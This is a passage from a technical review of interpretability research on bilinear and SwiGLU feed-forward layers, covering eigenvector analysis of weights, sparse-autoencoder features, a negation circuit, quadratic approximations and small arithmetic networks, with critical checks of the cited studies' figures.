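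Conversion also removes the distinction between a unit's gate and value weights. Breslow points out that an activation function on one projection breaks the symmetry between the two. At β = 0 the symmetry returns, and swapping the gate and value weights doesn't change the output. If a unit in the original model used its gate to detect a context and its value to carry information, the converted layer no longer enforces those separate roles.

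A first test, which would take little compute, is to compare the interaction matrices from just after β is set to zero with those from after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the matrices come entirely from the original weights and describe exactly the part of each SwiGLU layer's output that is the same for x and −x, so the comparison would show how much of that part remained. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) offers a suitable measure, called tensor similarity, which compares bilinear networks through their weights. The fine-tuned control with β fixed should go through the same comparison, because any fine-tuning on new text changes the weights somewhat.

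This test would miss the other part of the SwiGLU layer, which changes sign when the input does and which a bilinear layer cannot compute. If the converted model still needs that information, it has to compute it some other way, perhaps in the attention layers. To detect such a change, researchers would have to compare the two models' activations on the same text, for instance by checking whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model's activations still reconstructs the converted model's.

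## Features read from the weights of bilinear models

Pearce and colleagues' method uses only a layer's weights to rank the input directions that produce any given direction in its output. They tested it on networks that were bilinear from the start, first small image classifiers and then language models with up to 335 million parameters. They did not look for features in their converted TinyLlama.

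### From an output direction to eigenvectors

The calculation starts with a direction u in the layer's output, such as the one that raises an image classifier's score for the digit 3. Adding up the hidden units' interaction matrices, each weighted by the unit's contribution along u, gives a matrix Q. For an input x, the layer's output along u is xᵀQx. This is the sum, over every pair of input coordinates, of their product times the matching entry of Q.

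The next step keeps only the symmetric part of Q, as with a single unit's matrix. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it stretches or flips but does not turn. Each eigenvector v has an eigenvalue λ, the factor by which the matrix stretches it. If every eigenvector has length 1, the output is a weighted sum of squares:

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²

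Each term in the eigendecomposition of Q involves only one eigenvector, so a researcher can rank the eigenvectors by the absolute value of their eigenvalues and drop the low-ranked ones. Keeping the top k gives the closest approximation to Q possible with k directions. If a few eigenvectors are enough to approximate Q well, Q is approximately low-rank.

The simplest interaction is the product x₁x₂. Its symmetric matrix has 0.5 in the two off-diagonal entries and zeros on the diagonal. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue +0.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −0.5. For x = (3, 2), the eigenvectors contribute 0.5 × (5/√2)² = 6.25 and −0.5 × (1/√2)² = −0.25, which add up to x₁x₂ = 6.

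| Input | Term with eigenvalue +0.5 | Term with eigenvalue −0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (−3, −2) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |

When only one input is present, the two terms cancel, so a pair of large eigenvalues with similar sizes and opposite signs indicates an AND-like interaction, where the output needs both inputs. The comparison with AND holds only if the inputs cannot both be negative, as the last row shows.

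The matrix for a single hidden unit has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. For the unit with gate weights (1, 1) and value weights (2, 1), they are 3.08 and −0.08. Its gate and value point in nearly the same direction, so its output is nearly the square of a single linear function of the input. But a layer with 2,048 units adds up 2,048 such matrices, and the sum can have hundreds of eigenvalues of similar size, so experiments are needed to show whether a trained layer is low-rank.

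### Digits and clothes

The image classifiers had one bilinear layer between a linear embedding and the class scores. Pearce and colleagues trained them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They used an output direction for each class and turned the eigenvectors back into images with the embedding weights.

The top eigenvectors for digits resembled whole digits or characteristic strokes. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues matched the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two matched the lower part. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues matched shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothes, the eigenvectors matched edges, including the gap between trouser legs. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per class were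 large. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues kept ten eigenvectors per digit in a model with vectors of length 300, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

These features were also fairly stable. Between training runs of models of the same size, the top eigenvectors for each digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was higher for larger models. The features were less stable across sizes. When Pearce and colleagues searched models with vectors of length 30 for the best match to each top eigenvector of the length-300 model, the similarity was only 0.5 to 0.6, though this is still far above chance for images with hundreds of pixels, and the matched images looked alike.

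Adding random noise to the inputs during training made the features more digit-like. Without it, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the border that are almost always blank, a sign of overfitting. In the workshop experiments, which added noise to every layer's input, the noise also raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Dropout and noise on the hidden activations had little or no effect on the features.

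Pearce and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how input noise affects rank. Their main text describes the spectrum as lower-rank with more noise, but the measurements in their appendix show that noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, while weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced it. The measurements are more reliable. The training settings listed for language models include weight decay but no input noise, so the image results may overstate how well the method works on language.

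The eigenvectors can be used, without any training images, to construct patterns meant to make the classifier mistake other digits for a 3. These patterns lowered accuracy more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled, which is evidence that the eigenvectors describe something the classifier uses.

An eigenvector read alone can still be misleading. In one model, the three images that most activated the top eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Another eigenvector, with a negative eigenvalue, matched horizontal lines through the middle and probably cancelled the error. Squaring also makes an eigenvector's term the same for an input and its negative, so one eigenvector can represent two patterns. A single eigenvector for the digit 1 represented one slant with its positive pixels and another with its negative pixels.

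This symmetry helped in one case, the public interpretability challenge, where the rule labelled an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's inverse. Squaring an image's match with the picture computes almost exactly this rule, and a single eigenvector was enough for the task. The success is therefore weak evidence about rules that suit a quadratic layer less well.

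### Output directions from sparse autoencoders

In the digit classifier, the bilinear layer feeds directly into ten class scores, so the useful output directions are already labeled. The output of a layer in the middle of a language model goes through later layers first, so its directions have no such labels. Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find meaningful directions.

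An SAE's encoder compares an activation vector with each entry in a large dictionary and keeps only the strongest matches. Its decoder then approximates the vector as a weighted sum of those entries' directions. Because only a few entries can be active at once, training favours directions that recur in the data, and many of these correspond to recognizable topics, words or grammatical patterns. Pearce and colleagues mostly used dictionaries with four times as many entries as the vector has dimensions, and kept the 30 strongest matches for each token.

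For the eigenvector method, u is the encoder direction of one feature in an SAE trained on the layer's output. The sum of squares then gives that feature's activation. The interactions can be named with a second SAE, trained on the layer's input. Writing the input as a sum of this SAE's features turns Q into a table of how strongly each pair of input features contributes. With 2,048 input features, the table covers about 2.1 million pairs, including each feature paired with itself, but only 465 would matter on a token with 30 active features.

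The interaction strengths come from the weights, but the feature names come from text. An SAE trained on other text, or for longer, could give different names and output directions.

### A circuit for negation

In their most detailed language example, Pearce and colleagues found two output features in layer 4 of the TinyStories model that point in almost opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975). Both are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely, and the other does the same for negative words such as "bad" and "hurt".

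For the output feature that favours positive words, the strongest interactions were between input features for negation and those that favour negative words. Neither kind interacted much with itself, so the output feature needs both. After a negation, the layer turns a leaning toward words like "bad" into a leaning toward words like "good". An input feature that favours positive words interacted with negation in the opposite direction. These interactions with negation were all much larger than typical interactions, which had a standard deviation of 0.004.

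Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stood out from the rest, which is the same pattern as in x₁x₂. Any pair of terms with opposite signs equals a product of two projections of the input, which is what a single hidden unit computes. Here the cosine between the two projections is (0.62 − 0.66)/(0.62 + 0.66), or about −0.03, so they are almost perpendicular. Along this output direction, the two main terms of the 2,048-unit layer therefore act like one hidden unit.

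When Pearce and colleagues plotted the input features along the two eigenvectors, the clusters lined up with meaningful directions, including the difference between the output vectors for "bad" and "good" and the layer's input when the text was just "not". Each eigenvector is a combination of negation and sentiment, like (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the example, and its meaning would have been harder to recognize without the input features.

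The two terms reproduced the feature's activation moderately well, with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. They therefore explained about 44% and 58% of the variance, respectively. The circuit captures much of the computation, but the other eigenvectors also contribute a large share.

Pearce and colleagues say that they "cherry-pick" this circuit, so it shows that the method can find such circuits but not how often it does. They also report no experiment that removes the two terms from the layer and checks whether the language model's next-word predictions after "not" change, although they did run a similar causal test on the image classifiers.

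### Low-rank approximations in three language models

In a broader test, Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs at a layer about two thirds of the way through the TinyStories model and each of their two FineWeb models. For every output feature, they compared the true activation with an approximation from the top eigenvectors.

The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Most of the features with low correlations never became strongly active. These results are notable because each interaction matrix in the TinyStories model has up to 512 eigenvectors, but correlations of 0.65 and 0.75 correspond to only 42% and 56% of the variance.

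These figures cover only the inputs where the feature is active, which is about 1.5% of tokens for the average feature, since 30 of the 2,048 features are active on each token. Pearce and colleagues chose this measure because large activations seemed more meaningful, and they acknowledge that correlations are generally lower on other inputs. The measure cannot detect false positives, where the approximation is large but the SAE feature is inactive. A researcher who wants to know when a layer produces a feature would also need to count false positives.

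The correlations also depend heavily on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on one layer of the larger FineWeb model, each for twice as long as the one before, and used two eigenvectors per feature.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Share of loss recovered | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
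| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The average correlation more than tripled, while the usual measures of SAE quality barely changed. The bilinear layer was the same each time, so only the output directions account for the difference. Pearce and colleagues suggest that a "hidden" transition occurs near the end of SAE training. If they are right, a well-trained SAE finds directions that the layer computes in a simple way, and the correlation could serve as a new test of SAE quality.

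The table is also evidence against the explanation that every output direction of the layer is low-rank, since the undertrained SAEs would then have had high correlations too. But the result makes it hard to give a single correlation for the layer. These SAEs had dictionaries 16 times the vector length, and even the longest-trained one had a correlation below the 0.65 average that a single eigenvector reached with the smaller dictionaries. Its correlation was still rising when training ended, so longer training might have closed the gap.

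Pearce and colleagues report no matching feature analysis of a SwiGLU model, so their results don't show whether low-rank features are peculiar to bilinear layers. They measured agreement between training runs only for the image classifiers, so it is unknown whether two bilinear language models trained from different random starts would contain the same negation circuit.

### Perpendicular eigenvectors and overlapping features

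The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular even when the model's features are not. Suppose a layer sums the squared dot products of its input with two features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The eigenvectors are then proportional to f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The decomposition reproduces the layer's output exactly, but neither eigenvector matches one of the original features.

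Many features in language models probably overlap. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* lists superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, among the main obstacles to reading weights directly. This is partly because a single hidden unit then takes part in several features. The eigenvector method avoids this difficulty with hidden units because Q is the same however the layer divides its computation among them, but the method does not separate features that overlap in the input.

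Pearce and colleagues expect the orthogonality of eigenvectors to limit the method when an interaction matrix has many large eigenvalues, and they do not guarantee that each eigenvector has a single meaning. Their workshop paper describes hypothetical images in which each digit is confined to one quadrant. A single eigenvector could then contain four unrelated patterns, one in each quadrant, because the patterns would never occur together. Words and topics in text are sparse in a similar way. They suggest replacing the eigendecomposition with a sparse dictionary fitted to the weights, whose directions would not have to be orthogonal.

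### Several layers at once

The eigenvector method describes a single layer. Pearce and colleagues extended it to a two-layer digit classifier by treating each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before. The number of eigenvectors multiplies with each step back, so with vectors of length 300, each digit has 300 eigenvectors in the second layer and up to 90,000 in the first. The researchers judged that this approach alone was unlikely to help with very large models or realistic models with attention.

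*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this growth. The algorithm first rewrites the network, from input to output, so that the size of a direction's weights reflects its effect. It then works backward from the output and measures how much each direction between layers contributes to the whole network's function. Directions that contribute almost nothing can be removed.

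They applied it to a network with three bilinear layers, trained to recognize house numbers in street photographs. About 70% of the dimensions between layers were removable with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. The effective number of dimensions was far lower than when they analyzed each layer's weights separately:

| Position | Layers analyzed separately | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
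| Before layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Before layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Before layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The simple structure appears only when the analysis includes later layers, so single-layer results call for caution. A layer that looks complicated may compute many things that the rest of the network doesn't use. For language models, SAEs only partly address this, because they find directions that are common in the activations, which may not be the ones later layers use.

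The house-number network was also nearly linear in its first two layers. About 90% of the weight norm in those layers was in interactions with the constant input that serves as a bias. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors almost directly back to pixels, which produced recognizable digits. They expect deeper models to have interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

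The paper's abstract describes the bilinear networks' accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks, but in the paper's comparison they scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers. The method's memory use also grows with the cube of the vector length, so in a model with vectors of length 4,096, a single layer's tensor would have about 69 billion entries. The network had no attention layers, and nobody appears to have published the same analysis for a language model.

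### Quadratic features of activations

Other work by the same group uses quadratic features without requiring the language model to be bilinear. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* appeared in October 2025, and Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) followed it with a larger study, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. Each feature is a sum of squared projections, as in a bilinear layer, so its eigenvectors show the group of directions it responds to. Because the decomposed weights belong to the autoencoder, the method describes what the language model represents but not how its layers compute it.

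Some of the features were easy to interpret. One was positive on "for" in "for instance" and "for example" and negative on other uses of "for". Another distinguished "in" before a time from "in" before a place. Dooms and colleagues chose such examples by hand and left causal tests to later work.

The rank of these features depended on the autoencoder's design. When each feature could combine only a few directions from a shared list, five dimensions captured most features well. Without that restriction, most features used nearly all the available dimensions, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the activations more accurately. The layers of Pearce and colleagues' language models had no such restriction, yet many of their output features were close to low-rank. The two results concern different objects, but the contrast weakens the assumption that quadratic features are simple by default.

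Individual features also appear less stable in the autoencoders than in the digit classifiers. When autoencoders differed only in how strongly training favoured sparse features, their individual features agreed by just 15–50%, although the overall space those features covered agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity settings were similar. Dooms and colleagues conclude that the same structure can have several valid decompositions, and that researchers should ask which one is easiest to understand. If this also holds for bilinear layers in language models, a named feature or eigenvector could depend on analysis choices even when the underlying computation is stable.

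### Comparing networks and tracing circuits

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* uses tensor similarity to compare the whole functions that two networks compute, which avoids having to choose individual features. The similarity is 1 only if the functions are the same up to a positive factor, regardless of how the networks' weights are arranged. The measure can also compare the networks on a single output.

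In one experiment, the researchers added a small black diamond to some training images and labelled them all as 9. The network learned this backdoor with a 96% success rate and kept its high accuracy on normal images. Tensor similarity separated the networks before and after the change by 0.24, while a measure based on outputs for normal images separated them by 0.09. For the output for 9 alone, tensor similarity separated them by 0.43. It therefore indicated which output was affected without any example of the diamond, but the researchers acknowledge that they showed detection of changes more thoroughly than attribution to particular parts of a network.

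They also followed a two-layer language model through training and found sharp transitions that other measures showed less clearly. That model had bilinear attention and apparently no feed-forward layers, so the result is not evidence about features in bilinear MLPs. The measure also averages over random inputs that vary equally in every direction, unlike a language model's real activations. Two models could therefore score as different mainly because they differ on inputs that never occur.

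Riggs has described his research on circuits that span several layers as current work, but presented no results from it. In the comments on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, he explains that bilinear weights make it possible to trace the effect of adding a fixed vector s to a layer's input x. The output changes by two terms, one for s interacting with itself and one for s interacting with x. The weights determine the first term completely, but the second also depends on the text. Tracing a circuit through a whole model involves both kinds of term at every layer, along with attention. The negation example, from one layer of a small model trained on children's stories, appears to be the most detailed circuit published from the weights of a bilinear language model.

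## Whether SwiGLU models hold the same features

Pearce and colleagues found their negation circuit in a bilinear model, but most language models in use have SwiGLU layers. No published study appears to compare the features of two language models that differ only in whether they use bilinear or SwiGLU layers. The available evidence is mathematical results about single layers, experiments on small networks, and comparisons between other architectures. How strong a conclusion it supports depends on what "the same features" means.

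### Concepts, input directions and combination rules

Two models share a concept if the activations of both contain a direction for it. For example, both might have a direction that is active on "not" and "never". Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model can test this, but it doesn't show how either model computes the concept.

Two layers share input directions if they use matching directions to produce matching outputs. In a bilinear layer, these directions are the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix. The layers also share a combination rule if they combine the inputs along those directions in the same way. For example, a bilinear layer can multiply a negation feature by a sentiment feature, while a SwiGLU layer might do so only when its gate is positive.

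Two models can share features in one sense but not in another. A bilinear layer and a SwiGLU layer with identical weights read from the same directions, but a hidden unit with a gate of −2 and a value of −3 outputs 6 in the bilinear layer and 0.72 in the SwiGLU layer. Both models can represent negation even if one computes it in an MLP and the other in an attention layer.

If a bilinear model represents the same concepts as a SwiGLU model, studying it could reveal something about which concepts the SwiGLU model represents. An explanation like the negation circuit would carry over only if the two models also shared input directions and the combination rule.

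### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

*Towards Universality* (2024) compares features in Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, which has no attention and carries information forward in a recurrent state. These architectures differ far more than bilinear and SwiGLU models do. The researchers trained SAEs on both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They made the same comparison with a second transformer trained from a different random seed, and with a second SAE trained on the same transformer.

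| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A transformer with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| A second SAE on the same transformer | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. More than 30% of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature with a correlation above 0.95. Individual neurons had almost no counterparts in the other model, so comparing neurons would not have revealed the similarity.

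The correlation of 0.81 shows that part of the mismatch comes from the SAEs. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar effect in a one-layer TinyStories model. Two SAEs that differed only in their random seed did not find the same features, although features paired by direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. A comparison between bilinear and SwiGLU models therefore needs a baseline that compares SAEs trained on the same model.

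If a transformer and Mamba share most of their features, a bilinear and a SwiGLU transformer trained on the same text probably do too. But this is an inference from a different pair of architectures, and it applies only to which features the models learn. Mamba and Pythia learn similar features with very different mechanisms, so a high correlation between two models' SAE features is weak evidence that they compute those features in the same way.

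### Reading SwiGLU weights as if they were bilinear

A researcher could take the gate and value weights of a trained SwiGLU model, ignore Swish, and calculate interaction matrices and eigenvectors as if the layer were bilinear. Because SwiGLU(x) + SwiGLU(−x) = Bilinear(x), half of xᵀQx, where Q is the interaction matrix for an output direction, is exactly the average of the SwiGLU layer's outputs for x and −x along that direction. Shi and Fu call this average the even part of the output and the remainder the odd part. The eigenvectors describe the even part completely, but provide information about the odd part only to the extent that both parts depend on the same weights.

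In *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."*, Guy Dar uses the same relationship to argue that important directions in a bilinear layer stay important when the layer becomes SwiGLU. He defines a direction's strength as the output's size divided by the input's squared length, and shows that a strong direction x keeps at least half its strength in the SwiGLU layer for at least one of x and −x. His proof lets the input grow without limit, so that each sigmoid approaches 0 or 1. A hidden unit's sigmoid that approaches 0 for x approaches 1 for −x, so the SwiGLU outputs for x and −x add up to the bilinear output.

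Dar's bound holds for inputs of any size. Dar regrets that the proof needs very large inputs, which most models do not produce, but this requirement is unnecessary because the SwiGLU outputs for x and −x always add up to the bilinear output for x. If two numbers add up to 6, at least one of them must be 3 or more, and the same argument gives the bound for every input. It also covers inputs perpendicular to a unit's gate weights, which Dar handles separately, because the sigmoid is then ½ for both x and −x.

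The bound has limited practical value because it does not determine whether x or −x produces the strong output. Suppose the top eigenvector of a SwiGLU layer's interaction matrix points toward plural nouns. The layer might respond to plurals, to the opposite direction, or to both, and the eigenvector would be the same in each case. A language model's inputs also do not come in opposite pairs. If the strong response is to −x and no text produces −x, the eigenvector describes a response that never occurs on real text.

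Suppressed gates can also make the eigenvectors misleading. When the gate is −6 and the value is 3, half the bilinear output is −9, but the SwiGLU unit outputs only −0.04. An explanation based on eigenvectors would therefore predict large contributions from units whose output Swish reduces almost to zero.

Dar also warns that a SwiGLU layer may have strong directions that the bilinear layer lacks. For example, suppose two hidden units have opposite gate weights but the same value and output weights. With gates of 2 and −2 and a value of 3, their bilinear outputs are 6 and −6, which cancel. This happens for every input, so the pair's interaction matrix is zero and an eigendecomposition would find nothing. The pair still has a large effect in the SwiGLU layer, where the outputs are 5.28 and −0.72 and add up to about 4.6. Negating the input changes the sum to about −4.6.

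Within a single unit, the odd part is always smaller than the even part, by a factor of tanh(|g|/2) for a gate g, or 0.76 for a gate of 2. If the gate and the value are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the gate has a standard deviation of 1, the even part accounts for about 70% of the unit's mean squared output. This share approaches 100% for small gates and 50% for large ones. It could be higher or lower in a whole layer, because the even parts of different units can reinforce or cancel each other. Dar's argument is mathematical, and he does not measure the share in a trained model.

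### Quadratic fits to ordinary networks

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Nora Belrose and Alice Rigg account for the activation function instead of ignoring it. They calculate the quadratic function that is closest, on average, to the trained layer's output for inputs from a chosen distribution. This quadratic has interaction matrices, whose eigenvectors can be read like those of a bilinear layer.

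Finding the best fit is an ordinary least-squares problem whose predictors are the input coordinates and their pairwise products. Solving it requires averages such as the mean of φ(y)·x₁·x₂, where φ is the activation function and y is a hidden unit's value before activation. Belrose and Rigg assume that the inputs are Gaussian, which makes any projection of them Gaussian too, and prove that such averages then reduce to integrals over y alone. These integrals have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU, and a computer can approximate them to high precision for other activation functions.

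In a GLU, the gate and value are both projections of the input, so they are jointly Gaussian. The value adds one more factor to each average, but the theorem allows any number of Gaussian factors alongside a single activation function, so the same calculation works for SwiGLU.

For a SwiGLU layer without biases, the identity for x and −x gives the main part of the best quadratic approximation. Suppose x and −x are equally likely, as in a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The even part of the layer's output is quadratic, so the fit reproduces it exactly. The odd part changes sign with x, while a product of two input coordinates does not, so the two are uncorrelated and only linear terms can help fit the odd part. The best quadratic approximation is therefore half the bilinear layer plus a linear map. Its interaction matrices have the same eigenvectors as those calculated directly from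 the SwiGLU weights.

This result supports using those eigenvectors, since no other quadratic would fit better under the assumption. For the single unit with independent gate and value, the quadratic terms explain 70% of the mean squared output and the linear map another 12%, leaving about 18% unexplained. But activations in language models may not be centred on zero, in which case the best quadratic changes with their average, and its eigenvectors can differ from those of the raw weights.

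Belrose and Rigg's fit of over 95% of output variance comes from a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST digits. They did not test a GLU or a language model. They measured the fit on samples from a mixture of Gaussians that imitates the digits, not on the digits themselves. With 307,720 distinct products of the 784 pixels, the exact solution for the mixture would have taken too much computation, so they started from the closed formula for a standard Gaussian and improved the quadratic by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

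The top eigenvector for the digit 3 looked like a 3 for part of training, most clearly between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps. Later it developed visual artifacts, which Belrose and Rigg attribute to overfitting. In digit classifiers with bilinear layers, the eigenvectors similarly show recognizable strokes in good models and odd weights on border pixels in overfitted ones. But Belrose and Rigg did not measure the similarity between their eigenvectors and those of a bilinear network, so the only evidence of a resemblance is visual inspection of a few images.

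They tested whether their linear approximation captures something the original ReLU network uses by removing the directions most important to the approximation from the input images, one at a time. The network's accuracy fell below 50% after four removals and was close to guessing after ten, although a person could still read the digits. This is good causal evidence for the linear approximation, but they report no equivalent test for the eigenvectors of the quadratic one.

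### A gate designed to preserve the eigenvectors

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, look for a gate that keeps readable weights and lowers the loss. Their function, SQS, replaces a gate g with

(g − c · sgn(g)) / (1 + λ|g|)

where sgn(g) is the sign of g, c is 0.01 and λ is 0.5. For small gates, this is close to g itself, as in a bilinear layer. For large gates, it levels off near 2 or −2, so the layer's output grows roughly in proportion to its input instead of its square.

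Eigenvectors were calculated from the weights of an SQS layer with the method for bilinear layers, which ignores the gate function. In small classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors looked like digits and clothes. Averaged over five runs, the cosine similarity between the SQS eigenvectors and those of a bilinear network was at least 0.95 for the most important ones and never below 0.5.

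Those similarities are surprisingly high, given that Pearce and colleagues found only 0.8 to 0.9 between the top eigenvectors of bilinear networks of the same size trained from different starting points. One possible explanation is that Abohwo and Mosen gave both networks the same starting weights. Another is that they added strong noise to the images, which may push every network toward the same simple features. They don't report a similarity between two bilinear networks for comparison.

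The missing comparison with SwiGLU matters more here. Abohwo and Mosen trained SwiGLU networks on the same datasets but did not report those networks' eigenvectors. If they had also been close to the bilinear ones, readable weights would not require SQS. SQS is also a poor stand-in for SwiGLU because, without biases, an SQS layer gives the same output for x and −x, as a bilinear layer does, so it has no odd part that the eigenvectors could leave out. For example, if x produces a gate of 2 and a value of 3, both outputs are 2.985.

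The loss results are mixed. The image networks in the table had two layers, and the language model had four layers with vectors of length 128.

| Final loss | Bilinear | SQS | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1431 | 0.0834 | 0.0728 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5672 | 0.3890 | 0.3605 |
| TinyStories | 1.9065 | 1.9020 | 1.9042 |

On images, SQS closed most of the gap between bilinear and SwiGLU layers. According to the paper's discussion, SQS had the lowest final loss on MNIST, but the paper's table lists lower losses for both SwiGLU and GELU gates. Lower loss made little difference to MNIST accuracy, which was between 97.8% and 97.9% for bilinear, SQS and SwiGLU layers. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 84.6% for bilinear, 86.2% for SQS and 86.8% for SwiGLU.

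On TinyStories, SQS had the lowest loss, but all three models were within 0.005 nats of each other. The paper does not describe repeated runs for the language models, and their reported losses and perplexities do not match. A loss of 1.902 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.70, but the table lists 7.63. If the perplexities are correct, SQS beat the bilinear layer by 0.022 nats instead of 0.0045, and SwiGLU beat it by 0.008 instead of 0.002. Abohwo and Mosen did not examine the language models' eigenvectors, so they showed readable features only for images.

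### Small networks trained on arithmetic

The most direct comparison of how bilinear, SwiGLU and ReLU layers combine their inputs uses tasks with a known mathematical structure. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 97, where sums wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. Each network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each of the 97 possible answers.

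For each answer k, Nema and colleagues recorded the network's score for all 97 × 97 input pairs in a table. A perfect table has a 1 wherever a + b equals k modulo 97 and 0 elsewhere. They then applied a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites the table as a sum of waves, and calculated how evenly the power is spread over the waves:

H = −Σ P(u, v) · ln P(u, v)

where P(u, v) is the share of the total power at the pair of frequencies u and v. They call H the Fourier entropy. For a perfect table, the power is spread equally over 97 waves, so H is ln 97, or about 4.57. An entropy of 3.5 corresponds to about 33 equally strong waves, and an entropy of 2.0 to about seven.

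The study also tested networks on predicting the next state in a cycle of 400 states and on selective forgetting. In the forgetting test, the networks first learned the sum of two unrelated products and then trained on only one of them. An ideal network would keep that product at a strength of 60.

| Measure | Ideal | Bilinear | SwiGLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier entropy, addition modulo 97 | 4.57 | about 3.5 | plotted, no number given | below 2.0 |
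| Correct steps around the cycle | unlimited | about 80 | somewhat fewer | fewer than 10 |
| Strength of the retained product | 60 | about 60 | about 60 | about 30 |
| How the network receives its two inputs | | separately | joined | joined |

Sigmoid networks also had entropies below 2.0, while tanh networks had high entropies, which Nema and colleagues attribute to noise. On the cycle, SwiGLU fell between bilinear and ReLU but was much closer to bilinear. In a repeat of the addition task modulo 113, they describe the gated and bilinear networks as close to the theoretical entropy. In their discussion, they identify no task on which SwiGLU behaved like ReLU. On their account, multiplication brings SwiGLU close to the bilinear layer, and the extra activation function makes little difference.

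However, the networks differed in more than their activation functions. The bilinear network applies one projection to a and the other to b, so it can only multiply a projection of a by a projection of b. The SwiGLU network joins a and b into one vector and applies both projections to all of it, as a layer in a language model would, so it must learn from data which products to form. This difference in inputs could explain the bilinear network's lead, or it could hide a larger lead for SwiGLU.

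The study describes all networks as matched in parameters, but every network in the arithmetic task has a hidden width of 64. Because SwiGLU takes joined inputs, its two projections have 8,192 weights, while the bilinear network's have 4,096. A fair control would be a bilinear layer with joined inputs. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, a single bilinear layer that received both numbers in one vector reached perfect accuracy on addition modulo 113, which shows that such a layer can learn the task.

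An efficient and fully general solution would also have low entropy. For example, a network can add perfectly with a single wave by giving answer k a score of cos(2π(a + b − k)/97), which is highest exactly when k is the correct sum. The power then falls on only two frequency pairs, and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. So the low entropies of ReLU networks don't have to mean that the networks memorized a few frequencies, which is how Nema and colleagues interpret them.

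The bilinear network's entropy of 3.5 may also simply reflect the length of its vectors. The network represents each number as a vector of length 32, so its score table for any answer has rank at most 32. If it spread its power equally over 32 waves, the entropy would be ln 32, or 3.47. The same limit applies to multiplication modulo 97, where about 25 dimensions captured 90% of the variation in the tables, out of the 32 at most that a bilinear network of this size could have used.

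Adding the same amount to every answer's score can also lower the entropy, because it puts more power into the constant wave without changing any prediction. Hidden units with ReLU or sigmoid are never negative, so a constant component is likely, while tanh units vary around zero. That would fit the low entropies of ReLU and sigmoid and the high entropy of tanh. Nema and colleagues subtracted row and column averages from the tables for multiplication, but describe no such step for addition.

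The cycle task provides even less evidence about products of features. Its second input is a rule label that never changed, because there was only one rule. One of the two factors in the bilinear network is therefore constant, and the hidden layer is a linear function of the vector for the current state. The network stayed accurate for 80 steps without multiplying two varying inputs.

More confident predictions also score better under this method. Nema and colleagues put each network's predicted probabilities into a 400 × 400 matrix and multiplied it by itself to predict several steps ahead. Small probabilities on wrong states accumulate with each multiplication. If they had fed only the most likely state into the next step, any network that got all 400 single steps right would have stayed correct forever. The ReLU networks may therefore have failed early because their predictions were less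 certain, not because they had learned a different rule.

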